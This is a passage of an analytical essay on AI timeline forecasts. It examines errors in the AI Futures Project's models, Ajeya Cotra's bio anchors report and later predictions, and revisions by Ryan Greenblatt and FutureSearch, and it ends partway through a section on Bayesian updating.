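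The data could not settle the argument. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the data closely. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story. Five of them reached Lifland's 10-year threshold, in mid-2026, at the end of 2026, in mid-2029, in mid-2031 and in 2035, and the sixth never reached it.

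titotal also found a plain error in how the model handled AI's help with research. Lifland estimated that AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. He wanted the gain over 1 to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, the gain would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, and the speed 1.87. But the code applied the constant factor to the whole speed and gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

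The error showed up when titotal ran the model backwards and got a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Correcting the formula made the median forecast nine months later.

The median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 once the team added the other fixes prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. Lifland first commented under the critique that it would not significantly move the group's overall median, then edited the comment to say that it might. In July he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

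titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on such a model and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the question. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go to law school is acting as if it were far away. He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that this particular model deserves much weight. He has also agreed that its many free parameters are a reason to distrust it. The best argument for publishing the model is what happened next. A stranger could locate an error worth nine months, which nobody could have done with a bare statement that superhuman coders were likely in 2027.

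### The graph that did not come from the model

The group had also published a graph showing METR's measurements and a curve rising steeply to 2027. titotal found that neither model had produced the curve. Lifland had drawn a simplified version to give a rough idea of the scenario, and had run out of time to replace it. The curve's label gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%.

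Months later the group found that the curve didn't match its label either. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier. Doubling the logarithm of a number squares the number, so this curve is very different from the labeled one. It rose too fast in 2025 but reached about the same value at the start of 2027.

Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had cited new AI models' results close to this curve as early evidence for their view, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". The group later argued that the mistake had understated its case, because its actual forecasting model predicted shorter time horizons for 2025 and the same results would have looked more impressive against it. That is true for those results, but readers who wanted to test the forecast had been given the wrong curve.

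Correcting the model did not automatically discredit the scenario's date. Lifland told Filan on AXRP that the timelines model was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. It came late in the project, and the scenario's date came from Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Readers who thought the simulations had produced the year 2027 were therefore mistaken, as were critics who thought that refuting the simulations refuted the year.

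### Why the December dates were later

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released on 31 December 2025, replaced both earlier models with one that covers the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for software improvements that get more out of the same chips. The model projects effective compute from trends in chips and staff and from AI's growing help with research. It then uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs.

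The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. The group said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. This was the part of the old model where titotal had found the error. Removing these early speed-ups from the original version of the second model moved Lifland's median four years later.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Lifland's median for coding went from 2030 to early 2032, though the second date is for a slightly easier milestone. He had never fully believed the old model, so he had less to revise.

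Kokotajlo made most of his revision before the new model existed. By August 2025 his median for AGI was already the end of 2029, and he mentioned a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt when he announced it. The model's release added less than a year to the median he had been giving in November. Lifland, by contrast, attributes his own move to 2035 directly to the new model's early results.

### What moved in April 2026

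Three months later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and listed the inputs behind the new dates. METR had released version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements, and the group added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

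A simplified calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. It starts from a time horizon of 1.5 hours, the best 80% result that April, and assumes steady exponential growth:

| Doubling time | Task length required | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.0 | 66 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.0 | 48 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.4 | 42 months |

The waits are longer than Kokotajlo actually forecast because his model also lets growth accelerate. But about three-quarters of the reduction comes from the doubling time.

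Unlike the new test results, which were measurements, the doubling time was partly a judgement, because a forecaster has to decide whether to trust the whole trend since 2019 or the faster one since 2024. The group's estimate had been 4.5 months in April 2025, rose to 5.5 later that year, and was now back at 4 to 4.5. METR's data had always been consistent with both trends, and the group changed its mind about which would last.

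The required time horizon was almost entirely a judgement. Kokotajlo lowered it because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Opus 4.6 had also helped to shorten the estimated doubling time, so he may have counted the same evidence twice. Lowering the required horizon was justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured time horizon would suggest, since that would mean AI can automate coding at a shorter horizon than he had thought. It was not justified if he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured. It is unclear from the group's short explanation which was the case.

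### The uplift method

By August the group was openly dissatisfied with its reliance on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed two "huge weaknesses". The first was that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second was that people disagreed strongly about how much faster than exponentially time horizons would grow, which was close to titotal's main complaint a year earlier.

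The group's new favourite method used coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the benefit is the uplift minus 1. In its simplest form, the method assumes that this benefit grows exponentially:

*wait = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]*

The formula uses the idea Lifland had meant to put into the 2025 code, where the missing "minus 1" caused the nine-month error. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

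Other inputs give these dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Doublings | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 23 months | July 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

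The 3.5-month doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings and implies a doubling time of about two months. But by the later survey, staff had Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The group corrected for this by using the date when the trend would have reached a model that good, which gave 3.5 months.

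If staff always reported three times the real benefit, the estimate of present uplift would be wrong, but the doubling time would be right because the exaggeration would cancel out. If staff became more enthusiastic between the surveys, the doubling time would be wrong too. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both felt that growth was slower.

The 1.2x in the table is the top of the 1.04x to 1.2x range that METR found in a study published in February 2026. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and coding alone was presumably higher.

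Getting the endpoint wrong matters much less with this method. Raising the required uplift from 20x, Kokotajlo's estimate, to 32x, the full model's central figure, adds less than four months. In 2025, the gap between Jurkovic's 1.5 months and Lifland's 10 years made a difference of more than two years on the exponential curve. The largest uncertainty is now the present uplift, since starting from 1.2x instead of 2x adds a year. Researchers can at least run experiments to measure how much AI helps programmers today, although the experiments so far have not measured it well.

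In the full model, the doubling time also shortens as AI takes over more of the coding and speeds up research, so the model can produce earlier dates than the simple formula does.

### Three methods and one forecaster

The third method used revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they used a current growth rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then guessed what the leading company's annualised revenue would be when the Automated Coder arrived.

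Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He also checked the estimates against the pace of AI 2027, which again pointed to 2027 or early 2028.

The three methods can agree on a wrong date because they share inputs. All three use the same forecast of effective compute, so if companies get fewer chips than expected, all three dates are too early. Their evidence also overlaps, since Anthropic's recent models helped to lengthen the measured time horizon, raise the uplift its staff reported and increase its revenue. If those models reflect a temporary burst of progress, all three estimates are distorted.

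If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.7, an illustrative figure, the methods would be equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7), or 1.25, independent methods under the formula for effective sample size. Averaging them would then reduce the typical error by about 11%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

The same person also chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo had been thinking about these dates for years, and someone who expects coding automation around 2028 may find the inputs that produce that date the most reasonable. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

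Comparing the two forecasters' results is a harder test than comparing the methods. Lifland used the same model and three methods as Kokotajlo, but his median for the Automated Coder was 26 months later. If the evidence determined the answer as firmly as the agreement between methods suggests, their forecasts should have been closer. When a reader pointed out that their AGI forecasts were not converging even as the dates approached, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

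### From the model's output to a personal view

Each author then adjusted the model's result to get an overall forecast. In August, Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier to account for the pace of AI 2027 and narrowed the range slightly because the methods agreed. His 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

Lifland set his forecast later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet. He had done the same in April 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and his preferred model's was December 2028, and he was glad he had. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. In August he made a smaller adjustment because the new model had been tested more. He also thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress. His 80%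 interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, adjusted the probabilities directly. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to arrive at such numbers is to suppose that there is a one-in-four chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in that case the chances are only 30% and 50%:

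- By 2030: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
- By 2035: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

This calculation shows that, under Halstead's adjustment, a small doubt about the whole model can matter more than fine-tuning any single input. He did not publish a calculation like it himself.

An unknown mistake could in principle make a forecast too late as easily as too early, but three of the group's past errors shortened its forecasts, which gives some reason to expect another error in that direction. The 2025 formula exaggerated AI's early help with research. Until August 2026, the model also left out the time companies need to train a new AI before they can benefit from better software, which made the takeoff too fast. It also treated today's progress as if AI had contributed nothing to it, which would have made later progress look too easy.

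But the errors in the inputs have not all been in the same direction. The 5.5-month doubling time that the group used in December 2025 proved too long within a few months. Someone who added a year and a half in January to allow for unknown mistakes would have pushed back a forecast that was about to move earlier.

For the period after coding automation, the model's known omissions are reasons to expect earlier dates. The model doesn't count AI that designs better chips or automates the wider economy. In January Lifland's median for AGI was therefore a year and a half earlier than the model's, even though his median for the Automated Coder was later. Halstead dealt with the same omission by randomly choosing a maximum takeoff length for each simulation, either two years, five years, ten years or no limit. To allow for unexpected delays, he also included a 25% chance that the takeoff must last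 at least six months.

### When the question changes

Lifland became slightly more cautious about coding between April 2025 and August 2026, even though the median date hardly changed. The April 2025 median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, and the August 2026 median was January 2030 for an Automated Coder, which the group considers a somewhat lower bar. If Lifland's views had stayed the same, the date for the easier milestone should have been earlier.

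The longer series of AGI medians has the same problem. Kokotajlo's November 2023 entry was a forecast of when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs, and his November 2020 entry was about a "point of no return". Lifland's 2021 entry was about transformative AI. The group put them on one graph because they were the closest records it had. A change of a decade on such a graph is still meaningful, but a change of a few months between differently worded forecasts is not.

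The conditions attached to the forecasts have also changed. The April 2025 forecast assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe and no serious supply disruption, yet the authors' overall figures were meant to account for geopolitics. Later documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. In August 2026 the authors admitted that they hadn't thought much about this, and that some of them had been assuming no slowdowns. They decided that their dates would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

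Switching to a forecast that assumes no slowdown can shift a date without any change in the forecaster's view of the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out by then. The overall chance is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the overall median is later than November 2027. If the forecaster had been publishing that later date and then switched to November 2027, their timeline would appear to shorten. Nobody can correct the old dates for this, because the authors never recorded how much each had allowed for a slowdown.

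## Revising after a forecast has failed

How a forecaster should revise a failed forecast depends on why it failed. Suppose someone predicted that an AI company's revenue would triple in a year, and it grew sixfold. They may have started from an outdated revenue figure, in which case they should replace the figure and keep the method. Their method may have ignored something important, such as new products, and then a better starting figure won't help much. They may have misread good evidence, perhaps by dismissing early sales as a fad, and then they should check whether they made the same mistake in other forecasts. Or they may have given sixfold growth a 10% chance, in which case they should change little, because events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

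Most failures have more than one of these causes. Ajeya Cotra's record is useful for telling them apart because she has published her reasoning since 2020 and has often written about her own mistakes.

### The 2020 report

In September 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment. She warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the main graphs on social media. The report was about "transformative AI", which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

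Cotra compared the computation a developer could afford with the computation needed to train such an AI. The amount a developer can afford grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Nobody knew how much training would take, so she estimated it from biological comparisons, which she called anchors. One extreme anchor was all the computation animal brains had done during evolution. For more moderate anchors, she assumed an AI about as powerful as a human brain and varied whether it had to learn tasks that last seconds or years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

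Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. Kokotajlo expected AI much sooner, but in the comments on Cotra's post he called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He thought other forecasters should put their own inputs into her model instead of averaging her date with theirs. He accepted the model's structure but thought one input, the computation needed for training, should be lower.

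### Ten years earlier, two years later

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forward by a decade:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Chance by 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Her main reason was a fault in the model's structure. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build AI that could do the rest. For example, if people working alone would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

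She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. She expected that amount to double every two and a half years, so the error equaled about eight years of falling prices. But spending was also growing and algorithms were improving. The combined growth was about 3.6-fold a year, so a tenfold error shifts the date by less than two years.

Cotra counted one piece of evidence as a reason for a later date. New research suggested that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had thought. A reader found this strange because the research had found a more efficient way to train models, and companies could still use the old way. The result came from Cotra's decision to fix the size of the model by comparison with the brain. If she had fixed the required level of performance instead, the research would have been a reason to expect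 AI sooner.

Cotra acknowledged social pressure in both directions. She had a motive to change too little, because a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

Cotra's revision in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* went in the right direction but did not fix the input that turned out to be most wrong, the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter asked whether she still thought algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested about one year. Cotra had written that growing investment might speed up research, but none of the changes she listed directly corrected the doubling time.

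### The input that mattered most

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, checked Cotra's Bio Anchors report against what had happened since. He used figures that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI to test Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation had held up well, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they had improved by 200% a year.

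| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x follows from her other two figures. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in the bottom row. Much of the rest comes from companies running training for longer, which she had left out.

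Cotra had said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had halved every 16 months. This meant that efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the figure to 1.3 because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

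Her adjustment therefore went the wrong way, but on a logarithmic scale it accounts for only about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The study accounts for the rest. It may have measured AlexNet accurately, but treating AlexNet as a guide to frontier AI was a misreading of the evidence, and it produced a bad input.

A small yearly error has a large effect over such a long distance. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase in effective compute. At a steady rate, the wait would be:

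| Growth in effective compute | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|
| 3.6x a year, as Cotra assumed | 22 years |
| 8.3x, with only the algorithms corrected | 13 years |
| 10.7x, with everything corrected | 12 years |

Her full model gave later dates than this sum, but the sum shows why Alexander thinks correcting one number would have brought her very close to today's forecasts.

He also reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's figures. Besides the change in growth rates, Crox reduced the amount of computation the model required for *Takeoff speeds update*, because AI already seemed able to automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. The part of the shift that came from this reduction is unrelated to Cotra's mistake about algorithms.

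An input to her forecast that people could check after five years has failed. The forecast itself hasn't failed yet, because transformative AI has not arrived, and many of the earlier dates people now give are for AGI rather than for a tenfold increase in economic growth.

### Could she have known?

One reader suggested a less flattering explanation to Alexander: social pressure may have led Cotra to a respectable date around 2050, and if her figure for algorithms had been higher, she would have adjusted another figure to compensate. Alexander replied that there was only one suitable study at the time, and that the date would still have been much too late if Cotra had rounded its result up instead of down. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision had moved the date ten years earlier without changing that figure. The revision does show that a reasonable version of the model could have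 given an earlier date in 2020, but not that social pressure is the reason she didn't choose one.

Some critics had come close to finding the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model depended on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist was mainly concerned about the price of chips but mentioned in passing that there was little evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, expected algorithms to improve faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values, not ranges, for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

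A range for algorithmic progress would have helped Cotra's forecast. In the steady-growth calculation, letting algorithms improve by anything from 1.3x to 3x a year gives a wait of between 13 and 22 years, even with the other inputs fixed. Instead, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Readers could change the inputs, but few would have known which one to change.

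Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He expected researchers to look for a new approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s, so AI could arrive early either because the existing approach worked sooner or because researchers found a new one. Alexander thinks this argument was right, although the existing approach is the one that has worked so far. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) also claimed that badly reasoned timelines had controlled how Open Philanthropy and its allies spent their money. One reply was that medians exaggerate such disagreements, because Cotra had given transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036, which is high enough to justify spending a lot on it.

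The best correction to the 2020 model would be to replace its figure for algorithms, use ranges throughout and keep the basic comparison between available and required computation. Sometimes a forecasting model needs no correction. In *Updating my AI timelines*, another forecaster describes how they expected language models to struggle with a certain type of problem, then changed their mind after using ChatGPT and similar systems. They attributed the change to their own earlier ignorance rather than to any new ability in the language models. They had already built a forecasting model that predicted human-level language models by 2030, and wished they had trusted it.

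### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A forecast for the coming year gives its author quicker feedback. Cotra predicted that AI companies would have a combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Working through possible explanations on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she ruled out her misreading of the question as the cause. She had taken it to ask for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion, but she must have reached her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate.

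That starting figure was too low. Applying the same growth rate to the better figure of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion. The low starting figure therefore explains about 60% of her error on a logarithmic scale, and only the remaining 40% is a reason to expect faster growth.

In January 2026 she published medians for the end of the year, usually with a range that left a 20% chance on either side:

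| | January 2026 | Median for December | Range | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours | about 16 hours in May, at the limit of the test |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | none | 174 in November |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | $105 billion in August, without xAI |

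Cotra's revenue forecast seems to contain an arithmetic error. She called $110 billion a roughly fivefold increase, to match her best guess for 2025, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. The outcome will probably be well above her median but within her range.

The index passed her forecast weeks before the date she had given. It rose 20 points in the ten months after she wrote, nearly 60% faster than the 15.5 points a year she was extrapolating. But the starting score of 154 came from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the previous November, and measured from that release the rise was about 30% faster than her trend. Because she gave no range, nobody can tell whether missing by five points was a serious error or an ordinary one.

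### Seven weeks later

On 5 March Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon already looked much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and ten months of the year remained. The time horizon would reach 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, the average since 2019, or 68 hours if it doubled every four.

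The estimate was very uncertain, and someone who took the bottom of METR's interval and the slower trend would still expect only 14 hours by December. Cotra gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from precise instructions, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

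Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, which would require a doubling roughly every three and a quarter months. She expected such a speed-up because a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes one person a year is usually a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks or less. An AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage much larger projects, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. She doubted that this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

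Her January mistake came partly from how she read the evidence. She knew that the recent trend might be faster than the long-run one, but raised her median only from just under 20 hours to 24. According to Wiblin, time horizons had been doubling every four months since mid-2024. From Opus 4.5's level, that pace leads to about 46 hours by the end of 2026, above the top of her range. She had given a trend that was already about 18 months old less than a 20% chance of continuing.

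It may never be possible to check whether either number was right. Cotra had warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon.

She kept another forecast unchanged. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, so that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she thought 10% was about right again. She still expected AI to lack the judgement and creativity such automation would need, but she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled it out.

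### Ten tasks

In January Cotra had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about 20% for each harder one. On Planned Obsolescence (2026) she scored them as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
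| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as an admired one | Not done |
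| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's Pokémon forecast was correct, although she described it as "falsified". She had given an 80% probability that AI would be able to do it, and it was. The outcome of the mathematics paper forecast is ambiguous. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra thought AI had met the forecast in spirit.

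Her overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes gives weaker support for that. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August at an even rate, and there were three or four. If the tasks are independent, chance alone would typically move the final total by more than one in either direction. The evidence for faster progress comes mostly from mathematics.

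She did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events. In January, these had included a 5% chance of AI that outdoes the best human experts in every field and a 0.5% chance of an irreversible loss of control. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her probabilities for the extreme events were probably too high, so the faster progress may only have offset that error.

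By August she was also forecasting a slightly different milestone, "parity", which a company reaches when it would lose more by giving up its AI than by firing its human researchers. She expected it at about the same time as the original milestone. That is a reasonable simplification for a rough forecast, but in another post on Planned Obsolescence she warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the median wait.

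### Greenblatt's repeated surprises

In 2025, after GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt roughly halved his probability that AI research would be fully automated within three years. He largely reversed this in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

Part of that rise may come from the change in definition. He gave 30% for parity and perhaps 26% for full automation, the milestone he had used before. Going from 15% to 26% doubles the odds, so he was treating the new evidence as about twice as likely in a world where full automation comes by 2028 as in one where it doesn't.

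Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both clearly better than he had expected, but he did not revise much for these alone, since some models are bound to be bigger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. Suppose a jump this large has a 20% chance if progress is on the old trend and a 50% chance if it has sped up. One jump multiplies the odds of a speed-up by 2.5, and two independent jumps multiply them by 6.25. A forecaster who began with a 25% probability of a speed-up would go to 45% after the first jump and 68% after the second.

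New models are not really independent, because each builds on the last. If a company makes one lucky discovery, every later model will look good compared with the original forecast. A second surprise counts as new evidence only if the forecaster already raised their expectations after the first. Greenblatt says Opus 4.6 exceeded even the expectations he held after seeing the earlier models.

He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. In two of his own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. The AI could easily check its own work on these projects. It can write tests, try something, see what fails and keep going, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He had expected AI's time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long, and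 possibly more than 100 times.

Greenblatt responded to that error by changing his view of how much depends on whether AI can check its own work. AI can't easily do this in most AI research, because experiments are expensive and someone has to decide which are worth running. Simply lengthening every time horizon would have been the wrong response. He thought that AI was limited by its real abilities on METR's tasks, and that its horizon was two or three times shorter still on typical work inside AI companies. He also thought that AI still had poor judgement, and that this was improving more slowly than its other skills. These doubts help explain why the probability stayed below 30% despite such impressive results.

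Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's. He admitted that his numbers were unstable and that he had moved towards later dates in the week before publishing, just from thinking about it more. According to the title of a later post, which Wiblin lists, he would radically shorten his timelines if Claude Mythos really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. His private estimate was less than half that.

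### One year from FutureSearch

FutureSearch had been the most cautious of the groups that forecast when superhuman coders would arrive for AI 2027, with a median of 2032. It expected delays from research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. A FutureSearch forecaster wrote in *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) that the scenario had seemed far-fetched a year earlier and that many of its details now looked "scarily close" to reality. He moved the median to 2031.

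A one-year change can look too small. He asked whether the expected delays would slow development very much, and those delays were the main reason FutureSearch's date was later than the others. He also noted that the AI 2027 authors now estimated that time horizons, on which FutureSearch had relied heavily, were doubling every 4 months, down from 5.5. If the wait until 2032 shrank in the same proportion, the new date would be in 2030.

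But the 5.5-month estimate dates from late 2025, and FutureSearch did not move its forecast later when AI 2027 adopted it. The original figure, in April 2025, was 4.5 months. If FutureSearch had used something similar, the change to 4 months would shorten a six-year wait by about eight months, so moving the forecast by a year would be slightly more than the new figure justified. AI 2027 made a larger revision that April, but it mostly reversed an earlier one, so FutureSearch's date moved more over the full year.

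Much of the evidence in the update also has little to do with dates. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to Mythos, much as the company in the scenario keeps a dangerous model to itself. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its terms, and a judge had blocked the label. These events are good reasons to take the scenario's account of security and politics more seriously. The dispute also fits FutureSearch's prediction that governments would get in the way, but it is weak evidence of delay, since OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and expanded its contract.

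The case for restraint is somewhat better, although FutureSearch did not publish a calculation that would settle it. Its revision also looks smaller than Greenblatt's partly because the two reported different measures. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and expects that probability to rise by nine percentage points a year afterwards. The median is then late 2032. If the forecaster raises the 2028 figure to 26% and keeps the same yearly rise, the median moves to the second half of 2031. The forecaster could report this revision either as a rise from 15% to 26% in the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 or as a shift of little more than a year in the median.

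## How to tell a warranted revision from an overreaction

In early 2026 Greenblatt nearly doubled one of his probabilities, while FutureSearch moved its median by a single year. The size of a revision doesn't show whether the forecaster overreacted or moved too little, because that depends on how strong the evidence was. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, in which the forecaster multiplies the earlier odds of one view against another by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the first view is right than if the second is.

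### How far six months of data should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's time horizon is equally likely to double every 7 months, the long-run average, or every 4 months, the pace since 2024. Six months later, a new measurement shows 1.5 doublings. The 4-month rate implies that result (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5), while the 7-month rate implies 0.86 doublings (6 ÷ 7).

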